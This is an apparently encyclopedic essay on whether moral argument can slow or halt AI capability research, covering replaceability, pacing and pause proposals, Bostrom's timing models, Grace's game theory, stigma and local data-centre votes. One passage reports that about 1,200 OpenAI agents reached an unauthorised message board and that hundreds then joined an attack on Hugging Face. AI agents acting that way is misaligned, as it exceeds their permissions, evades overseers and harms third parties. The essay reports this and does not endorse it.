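# Whether moral argument can slow or halt AI capability research

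## What a moral argument would have to change

AI capability research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, such as solving harder problems or working for longer without supervision. Since at least 2000, scientists and engineers have argued that some of it is too dangerous to continue, and in 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies said in public that it should go more slowly. Even if these arguments are right, they may not change what anyone researches. A scientist may accept that her work endangers other people and carry on, or she may resign and her employer may fill the post within a month. The second difficulty is replaceability, the degree to which others do the work that one person, company or country gives up. A moral argument against capability research therefore has to change what people do as well as what they believe, and the change has to reduce or delay the research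 done worldwide.

### Capability research and its neighbours

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, divides an AI company's use of computing power into three categories, which are a convenient way to classify work in the field. Capability research trains stronger models and runs experiments to find better methods, such as rewarding a model for mathematical answers that a program can check. Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm, for instance by finding out what goes on inside a model as it produces an answer. The remaining computing power serves customers. All three uses compete for the same chips, and a company could in principle cut its capability research and keep selling.

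Applications and deployment both need a model that already exists. An application is a particular use of that model, so a firm that trains a general model further on X-ray images to help radiologists is working on an application. Deployment means making a finished system available, as when a company opens a chatbot to the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can also deploy a system internally, for its own staff. The distinction between an application and the underlying model matters for policy because a government can forbid a weapon or a kind of surveillance that relies on AI while the model itself goes on improving.

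Most people who work in machine learning are not doing capability research in this sense. The essay *Defining alignment research* puts most of the field under "applications research", which improves performance in fairly narrow domains and is unlikely to carry over to others. If that is right, an argument against capability research needs to reach far fewer people than the size of the industry suggests.

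Capability research is hard to separate from safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes AI safety as a poorly defined field whose benchmarks, or standard tests, have an unclear relation to general capability. A textbook page, *Safety and General Capabilities*, warns that safety research may speed up capabilities by accident. For example, training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers made them better behaved, but also made them worth paying for. So a researcher who moves from capabilities to safety for reasons of conscience may still contribute to the capability progress she wanted to slow.

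Internal deployment raises a harder problem because a company's staff can use its models for AI research. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little human work. In June 2026, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* still described it as a prospect. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic.

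Gan's model shows how this would alter the question. Capability there improves at the rate

φ(F) × (xK)^ε

where K is the laboratory's total computing power, x is the share that goes to capability research, F is the capability of its best model, and φ(F) is how productive a model of that capability is at research. Gan sets ε at one half, so four times the research computing power gives twice the speed. He lets φ grow tenfold between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outdoes top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The scenario rests on one forecasting group's judgments, and nobody has measured these quantities. Still, the formula has no term for the number of human researchers. In a laboratory that worked like this, half the scientists could walk out on principle and the pace would hold, as long as the computers stayed on the same task. Laboratories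 in 2026 still need their scientists. The more of the work their models take over, the more a moral argument has to reach whoever controls the computers.

### Who builds frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one requires chips above all. Bengio and colleagues describe a first stage of training that runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors. Developers also need huge collections of text, images and other data, workers to clean and label them, and engineers who can manage training on that scale. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

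As of December 2026, the strongest models open to the public come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their American competitors include Meta and xAI. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are some months behind, and they let anyone download the weights of many of their models (the numbers a model learns in training). A developer that later changes its mind cannot recall the weights it has published. Bengio and colleagues also list general-purpose language models from France, Canada, South Korea and Switzerland, though not all of these are at the frontier. A small number of executives therefore decide how fast the frontier moves, which should make persuasion easier, but each of them is also watching what the others do.

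### Pacing, pause, moratorium and ban

People who object to the present speed of capability research want different things. One is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the rate at which capabilities improve, without stopping. Amodei, who argues for it, writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes a small example, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve future ones.

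A pause is a temporary stop to some or all training of more capable models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training for its next system until at least January, which came close to a pause on a single model.

A moratorium is an agreed stop to a line of research, usually until stated conditions are met, and a ban is a prohibition with no set end date. Few proposals are for bans in this strict sense. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), most plans to limit AI development are meant to end eventually, because broad restrictions would prevent AI's benefits as well as its dangers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) covers a worldwide moratorium on AI chip production and a prohibition on particular lines of algorithm research. It also cites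 a proposed treaty, in effect a very long moratorium, that would prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for two decades.

Evidence for one of these measures is not evidence for another. Amodei wants pacing, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026). His acceptance of a 14-day wait doesn't show that he would accept a year. Some critics consider the wait inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who needs to stop but offers to slow down slightly. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause as soon as possible, followed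 by negotiations with China over an international slowdown.

The measures also affect danger in different ways. Gan separates state hazard, which builds up every month that a model of a given capability is in the world, from step hazard, which comes with each advance to a stronger model, regardless of how quickly the advance happens. Suppose that progress that would take 18 months at full speed takes 30 instead. The step hazard is the same, but there are 12 more months of state hazard. The delay helps only if safety researchers use it to make the models less dangerous. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but the models already in use continue to produce state hazard.

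Anyone proposing a halt must also choose what to stop. The regime in *The Closing Window* (2026) would cap the computing power used for training and restrict research that raises general capability, but let people keep using existing systems. A cap alone would not be enough. As *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains, capabilities come from both computing power and algorithms, so limiting one leaves developers free to advance through the other.

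### What makes an argument moral

A moral argument gives someone a reason to hold back that does not depend on personal gain or fear of punishment. In this field the most common reason is harm to others. Another is that the people who would bear the risk have never consented to it. Some writers add that scientists have a special duty to foresee what their work makes possible and to warn of it. A researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 appealed to both harm and consent with the phrase "gambling with our lives", since people may risk their own lives but may not risk others' without their agreement. Amodei also appeals to consent when he writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

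There are also moral reasons to continue capability research. Amodei opens his September essay with the diseases that AI might cure and with his father, who died of an illness that became curable a few years later. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" while proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A researcher who continues capability work may have weighed the moral arguments and concluded that they favor continuing, so continued research is weak evidence that moral argument has no force.

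Moral motives are hard to separate from self-interest. A company may slow down because an accident would ruin it, or because it is ahead and wants its rivals to stop advancing. The headline of a commentary republished as EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) raises the question of whether the September calls were a safety pause or a "strategic retreat". When the feared harm is everyone's death, a researcher who is afraid for others is also afraid for herself. As a rough test, restraint that loses someone a salary or a commercial lead, when nobody could have punished them for refusing it, is better evidence of a moral motive than restraint that benefits them.

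A law binds even people whom no argument has convinced. But legislators need a reason to pass it, and that reason may be moral. If moral argument led to the law, the law counts as an effect of that argument, even if companies obey only to avoid a fine.

### Five routes from argument to research

A moral argument can act most directly by persuading individual researchers. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who spoke of gambling, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He resigned over what he regarded as unsafe development practices and a tendency to underestimate the technology, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Not every researcher with serious concerns resigns. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) records that Evan Hubinger, who tests alignment methods at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI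 kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent, yet stayed. An employer can replace a researcher who resigns, but a resignation can also draw public attention. Coxon's posts were seen by 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

A profession's norms are its members' shared expectations about how a decent colleague behaves. AI research has no licensing body that could bar anyone from practising, so its norms have to work through hiring, peer review and reputation. The textbook advice to watch for side effects on capabilities is one such norm, and nobody enforces it. Researchers can also make collective statements. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown to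 begin.

Company policy has a wider effect than one person's refusal, because executives decide how the company's computers are used. They can postpone a training run or admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors working inside the company with access like that of its employees. But as Rosenbacke and colleagues write, "Each company can slow its own pace. None can slow the others." They propose that a laboratory first publish who inside it has the power to stop a project, which it can do alone and without slowing down. A contract giving an outsider that power would come later, followed by a law.

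Public opinion and law can constrain every developer in a country, including those whose executives remain unpersuaded. To use that route, a moral argument must persuade voters and legislators, who know less about the research than the researchers do but have less to lose from a delay. In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

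Agreement between states is the only route that directly binds developers abroad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that anyone who built superintelligence, anywhere, would threaten everyone, so enforcement has to be global. Governments would have to be persuaded that the danger is real, and then that other governments are acting in good faith or that this can be checked.

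People hold three positions on whether any of these routes leads to less capability research. One is that moral argument will fail, because scientific curiosity, competition and money from many countries will always lead someone else to do the work. Another is that it can succeed, because researchers, companies and governments sometimes refuse work they judge wrong, and enough refusals change what the world researches. The third is that it works only if rivals slow down together, because they are in what game theorists call an assurance game, where each prefers to hold back if the others do and to go ahead if they do not.

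## The case that moral argument will fail

Some people who expect moral argument to fail accept that the danger is real. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned that AI could help terrorists kill millions of people or could escape human control. He still called the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the method for building it is simple and needs little beyond data and computing power, so if one company held back, others would build it "nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He wrote that with so much money and military power to gain, and no means of enforcing a halt, "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop".

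He attributed this to the size of the reward, calling AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation struggles to restrain it at all. American policymakers had largely rejected even the modest measures Anthropic asked for, such as controls on chip exports.

### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the case runs like this:

1. Science rewards discovery and openness. A researcher who finds a way to make models more capable earns credit by being first and by publishing, and nobody can take back a published method.
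2. A company that stops loses customers, investors and staff to one that does not.
3. A country that stops loses economic and military power to one that does not.
4. There are moral reasons to go on as well, so many of the people the argument would have to move can continue with a clear conscience.
5. Therefore moral argument will not much reduce the capability research done worldwide.

The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. They describe what people lose by refusing, and people sometimes accept such losses. A company that halts alone also falls behind its rivals, but a halt could bind the rivals too. The argument therefore needs a further premise, which Amodei supplied when he wrote that no meaningful enforcement mechanism exists, though much of his case would no longer hold if somebody built one.

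The claim about openness fits universities better than it fits the leading AI companies, which keep many of their methods secret. Their discoveries therefore spread more slowly than the scientific custom of publishing would suggest. But curiosity and competition for credit also motivate researchers inside companies, and Chinese developers still publish the weights of strong models.

Amodei's position in January was also narrower than the conclusion above. He thought "a slight moderation" of the pace was possible. Democracies would deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, then use the time gained to build more carefully, under laws that covered all their own companies. He ended by hoping that enough people would stand on principle against their economic interests. So he expected moral appeals to affect how people build AI, but doubted that they could stop its development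 or slow it much.

### "Someone else will build it"

The case depends mostly on replaceability. If a company gives up an amount of research W and others do a share s of it instead, the world's research falls by (1 − s)W. People who say that someone else will build it mean that s is close to 1. Amodei's "nearly as fast" implies a slightly lower s.

Even if s were exactly 1, that would not make the work permissible. A guard who refuses to beat a prisoner may know that the next guard will do it. The refusal does not help the prisoner, but the beating is still wrong, and the first guard still has a reason to take no part in it.

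Replaceability matters more to someone who judges actions only by their results. On that view, a researcher who cannot prevent the work may do some good by doing it more carefully than her replacement would. When Amodei returned to the subject in November 2026, he gave a similar reason for founding Anthropic, saying that the company could make the total risk lower than it would be without the company. He described a "race to the top" in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice, candidates choose the company because of it, and he asks them to tell the employers they turned down why. He says those employers then almost always take an interest in the practice.

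This defence fits poorly with full replaceability. If one company's example changes how carefully its rivals work, its presence may also change how fast they work. Amodei says the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Such a company would therefore have slowed the field at least a little by staying out.

The share s also depends on how many others refuse. An employer can replace one engineer who resigns with the next candidate, but if a thousand resign, employers run short of people with the right experience and have to pay more for less able ones. Similarly, if one laboratory in ten stops, the other nine can take up its work, but if all ten stop, nobody is left to do it. So even if each laboratory's refusal would change little on its own, it doesn't follow that all ten refusals together would change little.

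Amodei's January argument does cover the case in which many refuse, but it relies on a separate claim about what authoritarian countries could achieve without the companies now in the lead. The ease of replacing one engineer is no evidence for that claim.

### Amodei's later call for pacing

In September 2026, eight months after calling a substantial slowdown untenable, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He was convinced by a sharp acceleration in progress since about the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement, and by a July incident involving OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own). According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them reached an unauthorised message board and exchanged about 70,000 messages in a week. Around 700 then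 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an AI software company. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

He had left room for such a change in the January essay, where he wrote that much stronger action might become justified given "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". His stated values look the same in both essays, so the new evidence seems to have persuaded him. But evidence of danger persuades only people who already consider the danger a reason to hold back, and here it led the head of a leading company to ask for something close to what he had ruled out.

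His September plan has the United States and other democracies attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", but he did not say he had found a way to convince them. In November he still opposed a pause, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and people can build it safely. On safety, he promised that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". By the January reasoning, stopping would achieve very little, since others would build the same thing nearly as fast. The promise makes sense if a company should refuse to do grave harm whatever its rivals do, or if its refusal might influence them. People who expect moral argument to succeed rely on both ideas.

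### The moral cost of delay

The last reason to expect moral argument to fail is that holding back also does harm. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he says he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If he is right about the cures, a year's delay means some people die who would have lived.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument in the most detail. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) starts from the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom compares developing AI to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease who will soon die without it. Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, which a sensible person declines to play.

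His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

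(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the assumed lifespan. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be one in three.

The 97 per cent figure does not mean that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable when waiting could lower it. Bostrom's next model lets safety research reduce the risk over time, and the best waiting time becomes

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

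where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. Take a starting risk of 50 per cent. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about nine years. If it removes half each year, the wait falls to about four, because the work is soon done. If it removes only one per cent a year, waiting gains so little that immediate launch comes out best.

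Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, a constant rate chosen to match 40 years of remaining life. The actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year, since most people are not yet old. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, waiting is worthwhile at Bostrom's death rate only when the starting risk is above about 19 per cent. At the actual death rate, the threshold is closer to 6 per cent.

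Bostrom also argues that the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Once a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers can test it directly and use it in their work, so he expects safety to improve fastest in the first weeks and months afterward. He advises moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should move sooner.

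These results count only people alive now. Anyone who also cares about future generations has to count everything that extinction would prevent. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work found that even very long delays could be justified on that view if they made extinction less likely. The surgery comparison also leaves out consent, because a heart patient decides about his own operation, while a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone. In the LessWrong discussion *optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic accuses the analysis of "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems" and expects people to quote it as a case for acceleration anyway. A reply defends it as one component of a fuller moral view. Bostrom says that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

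Delay could do moral harm besides the deaths. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that when the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in November, the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". Bostrom also warns that a pause could create a powerful control apparatus, and that an exemption for national security could push the work into the military, where the public could see less of it.

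He also worries that a temporary halt might never end. Each time the launch date arrived, decision-makers who were neither old nor ill could postpone it again. Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, considers this unlikely. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares the worry to that of a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, she argues, people will not forget about it. She thinks the stakes of regulating too much are tiny compared with those of regulating too little.

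The harm from delay is a serious reason to continue, and people can hold it in good faith, but argument could still persuade them to wait. In Bostrom's own equations, the right length of delay depends on how likely catastrophe is and how much safety research would reduce that likelihood, so someone who learns that the risk is higher than she thought may have to change her mind about waiting.

### What a pause would be for

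The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a different objection in September 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders quoted Patel's description of the OpenAI agents in a call for an immediate pause (Sanders 2026, *Pause AI Development NOW*). Patel thought that "pausing right now would increase the risk of AI takeover", meaning the risk that AI systems seize power from people. He wrote that a pause might be important at some point, but that its supporters need to explain clearly what it is for.

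Tech Times UK reported that he would support a pause to prepare the systems about to start an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid recursive self-improvement. People would use the time to make sure those systems were well monitored, robustly aligned (reliably doing what people intend) and able to align their successors. He also warned that a worldwide pause would be hard to sustain. If it can last only a limited time, starting too early could use up the months that matter most. Bostrom describes a political version of the same problem, in which people who see no benefit from an early pause may refuse a later one that would have helped. Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, opens with a similar remark: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

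Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues in an interview on Patel's podcast, published as Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that laboratories should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and an American laboratory that saw its models going wrong could no longer risk slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50 per cent if developers proceed as fast as they can. He wants both alignment and security to be ready before they continue.

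Amodei had once asked others Patel's question. He thinks slowing down made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He considers current models a "gold mine" for this research, and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doubts that a year or two is enough. He expects making the risk very small would take many years, and he would use an early pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

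People who would rather delay a pause until AI reaches human level, when it could help with safety research, also have to show that a pause will still be possible then. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, thinks it would be harder than pausing now. One reason to agree is that the commercial and military rewards will be closer at that point, and AI will be doing more of the research itself.

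Patel's objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that no argument can bring about a pause. If that claim is true, there is no need to fear a mistimed pause. Bostrom notes that a failed campaign could still do damage. If no catastrophe follows, the people who warned of one lose credibility, and talk of AI's strategic importance may drive countries to compete harder. But he says a failed campaign could also bring more funding to safety research, as a more acceptable alternative to a pause.

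### The overhang objection

Patel warned that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during a worldwide pause, which is the overhang objection. A pause on training does not by itself close chip factories or stop researchers from finding better algorithms. When the pause ends, developers can use all the accumulated chips and algorithms at once, and capabilities jump.

Suppose that the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every year, and that a pause lasts three years. The first run after the pause can use eight times as much computing power as the last run before it. Without the pause, developers would have reached the same scale by then, but they would first have trained models with two and four times as much. Researchers would have found faults in those weaker models, and the public would have had time to adapt to them. In this example, the pause does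 harm by skipping the intermediate models, even though it never produces a stronger model than the world would have had by that date anyway.

A commenter on the post *ai pause will likely backfire* expects that after a pause, progress would return gradually and only partly to its earlier trend, so that powerful AI still arrives later but "crunch time is shortened". Crunch time is the last stretch before powerful AI, when safety researchers can study systems close to the real one. It is reasonable to expect only a partial catch-up because companies have less reason to buy chips for training runs they may not carry out, and because engineers learn from each generation of models how to build the next, which makes it hard to skip two.

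Shortening the final stretch could still matter a great deal. If a pause delays powerful AI by two years but cuts the final stretch from twelve months to eight, its value depends on whether safety researchers gain more from the extra two years than they lose from the missing four months. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest once the real system exists, and if he is right, those four months are a large loss. If researchers can already learn most of what they need from current models, as Amodei suggests in his September essay, the two years are worth more.

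The size of the overhang also depends on what the pause covers. Christiano's proposal would hold back algorithms, though chips could still accumulate. A halt on large training runs alone would let both chips and algorithms accumulate. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, where nobody could control them. A halt that also covered chip production and algorithm research would leave a much smaller overhang, but governments would have to inspect many more factories and laboratories.

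## The case that moral argument can succeed

In 2000, before any company was building frontier models, Bill Joy argued for giving up dangerous AI research. *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay he wrote for Wired while chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could each produce things that copy themselves beyond anyone's control. He thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030. He rejected escape into space because it would leave most people behind, and defensive shields because he thought they would be at least as dangerous as the threats. The only alternative he saw was "relinquishment", holding back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

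Joy was encouraged that the United States had stopped developing biological weapons without waiting for any other country. It did so because the weapons would take enormous effort to create, and terrorists or hostile states could then easily copy them. That reasoning was about American security at least as much as conscience. The 1972 treaty banning the weapons also protected people less than Joy suggested, since the Soviet Union signed it and kept a large secret programme. His account of the atomic bomb is more discouraging. After Germany surrendered in 1945, some of the physicists felt that the work should perhaps stop, because they had started it out of fear of a German bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, who led them, argued for continuing, and they did. Joy attributed this mainly to momentum, as the first test was close.

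He expected relinquishment to be harder to check in commercial technologies than in weapons, because inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work inside companies that guard their secrets. He therefore wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if they would suffer greatly for it. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, a reply published that May, called his thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic.

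### Katja Grace on slowing down

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down without examining that idea. She wrote that they were willing to try to build a perfectly good superintelligence, but thought it hopelessly ambitious to persuade large numbers of people to wait. She asked them to judge both projects by the same standard. She tentatively guessed that a slowdown was wise, but did not claim to have shown it.

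This description of the debate is out of date, now that company heads and senators publicly argue about slowing down AI. But Grace also objected to dismissing a rule unless it stops every dangerous project, or a delay unless it lasts forever. People still reason this way when they say that someone else will build it anyway. Governments and public opinion can change a good deal even during a two-year delay.

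Grace answered the worry that China or a careless company would race ahead by arguing that people had assumed the wrong game. Suppose two players each choose whether to spend 1 unit on building. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. But an AI that nobody controls might destroy what both players own. The table gives one player's payoff, and its last column averages the two before it.

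| This player | The rival | Arms race | Building destroys everything | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Holds back | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Holds back | Builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Builds | Builds | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, each player does better by building, whatever the rival does. If building is certain to destroy everything, it is never the better choice. If the risk of destruction is 50 per cent, each player does best by copying the other. With these payoffs, a player should always build when the risk is below 45 per cent and never when it is above 90 per cent.

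Grace made the numbers up, and she notes that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of the research. Assuming a larger loss changes only one of the thresholds. If each player loses 100 units from destruction, building alone stops being worthwhile once the risk passes about 8 per cent. But a player whose rival is already building still does better by building too at any risk up to 90 per cent, because a second builder adds no danger in this model. So an argument about how bad extinction would be can persuade people not to start a race, but is much less persuasive to someone who believes that a rival has already started.

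Grace also tried a richer model, in which each side divides its effort between capabilities and safety, and half of one side's safety work carries over to the other. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and the rival spends nothing on safety, yet the best response is still to put everything into safety. That choice gives up any chance of finishing first, but it brings the rival's system halfway to full safety. The result depends on the rival using the safety work, and Grace says that her models are probably not very good. They do show, however, that the inference "they are racing, so we must" needs a supporting argument.

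### Technologies that people have given up

Grace argues that technology is not inevitable by listing valuable things that people have delayed or avoided for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear power, geoengineering and the early genetic experiments that scientists suspended around the Asilomar conference. Her best example is human genetic modification. It could make a country more competitive, yet hardly anyone pursues it, and a scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. Countries reached this position without explicitly coordinating.

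Another of Grace's examples shows that caution can do harm. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also argues that economic forces are weaker than people think, even when nobody objects to a technology. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

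*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, draws on a larger collection of cases. Maas defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it, but he also includes long delays, whatever their cause. For centuries, people in England did not use mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The deliberate decisions he lists include not building Edward Teller's proposed bomb, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Three countries abandoned radiological "death dust" even after an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Governments also gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began.

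The method is to find technologies that looked promising at the time and ask why nobody built them. Maas thinks historians undercount such cases because people remember the weapons that states built and forget those that were only proposed, or assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. That is a fair point, but even a complete list would not give a success rate, because that would also require counting the failed attempts to stop a technology.

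Many of the decisions on the list also had little to do with morals. Some projects ended because of cost or infighting, and Maas finds that treaties, reputation, public pressure or genuine concern about risk played a part in only a few. He adds that restraint was easier where development was long and uncertain, nothing could be sold along the way, and a single institution controlled the work. By contrast, several companies compete to develop AI, and they sell each model they build. His cases refute the claim that somebody always builds a promising technology, but they are weak evidence that moral argument can hold back one that already earns so much money.

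### How moral stigma would work

Many people can be led to refrain from something without an explicit agreement. Grace points out that many people find Victorian clothes beautiful, but almost nobody wears them in the street because it would seem strange. In 2023 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that moral disgust could deter people from AI research in the same way, and more forcefully.

Miller expects the stigma against AI to begin with harms that people can see, such as lost jobs, sexual uses of AI or killings by hacked drones. These would connect with fears that films and novels have spread for generations, and people would come to regard AI as evil. The stigma would then spread to anyone who works on AI. Researchers would lose friends and status, and many would move to fields such as cybersecurity or computer games, where their skills still pay well. Investors would avoid AI companies.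 If a large corporation owned an AI laboratory, its share price would fall until it closed or sold the laboratory.

Suppliers then withdraw too, from cloud-computing providers to banks and law firms. A company that cannot get insurance would face the same difficulty, though Miller does not discuss insurers. Finally, politicians pass laws. Miller thinks this is much easier once the public condemns an activity, as happened with chemical weapons and human cloning. Ordinary people help enforce those laws by reporting violations.

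If moral argument could attach a stigma to AI capability research, it would answer much of the objection that anyone who refuses to take part will be replaced, because a stigma makes every job candidate, investor and supplier more reluctant at once.

But stigma does not deter everyone equally. Miller observes that researchers in long-stigmatised subjects, such as behaviour genetics, have become a self-selected group of stubborn and disagreeable people. An AI laboratory that lost its most conscientious staff might be left with those least open to moral argument. Grace reports the writer Scott Alexander's similar worry that criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies. Losing staff also matters less as AI does more of the research, which makes Miller's argument depend more on money, suppliers and law.

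### The data-centre votes of November 2026

American voters have since partly tested Miller's prediction. On 3 November 2026, they voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, the buildings that house the computers for AI and other internet services. This count, which covers ten states, comes from CNBC and is quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

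Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four towns there that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts and five that banned them outright. A campaigner told Ruddock, for *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026), that several Ohio measures passed with more than 70 per cent of the vote.

The results for Congress are harder to interpret. Democrats won heavily, but Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided few votes outside some local races and the ballot measures. In a poll that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) cite in *AISN #85*, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But more voters named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living, and the question did not separate AI from data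 centres.

Groups favouring AI safety or hostile to the AI industry also outspent groups that oppose regulation, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Two of the anti-industry groups targeted 11 candidates between them, and all 11 lost. In a Democratic landslide, many of them might have lost anyway.

The opponents of data centres talked mostly about electricity bills, water, pollution and noise. Some of this is moral argument. Mahoney connects the votes to a long struggle against environmental racism, in which Black communities have demanded a say over the polluting industries built near them. Their argument, like the case against capability research, appeals to harm and lack of consent. But it concerns where a building goes and who suffers from it, so someone could accept all of it and still want AI to improve as fast as possible.

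Survey evidence suggests that most opponents of data centres mean what they say. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the share of adults opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 49 per cent in the spring to 61 per cent in the summer. The share expecting AI to be bad for the country did not change significantly over the same period (42 per cent, then 39). Frequent users of AI were much less likely than non-users to expect harm from it (29 per cent against 54), yet opposed local data centres almost as often (60 per cent against 64). If fear of AI were driving the opposition, the two attitudes should have moved together.

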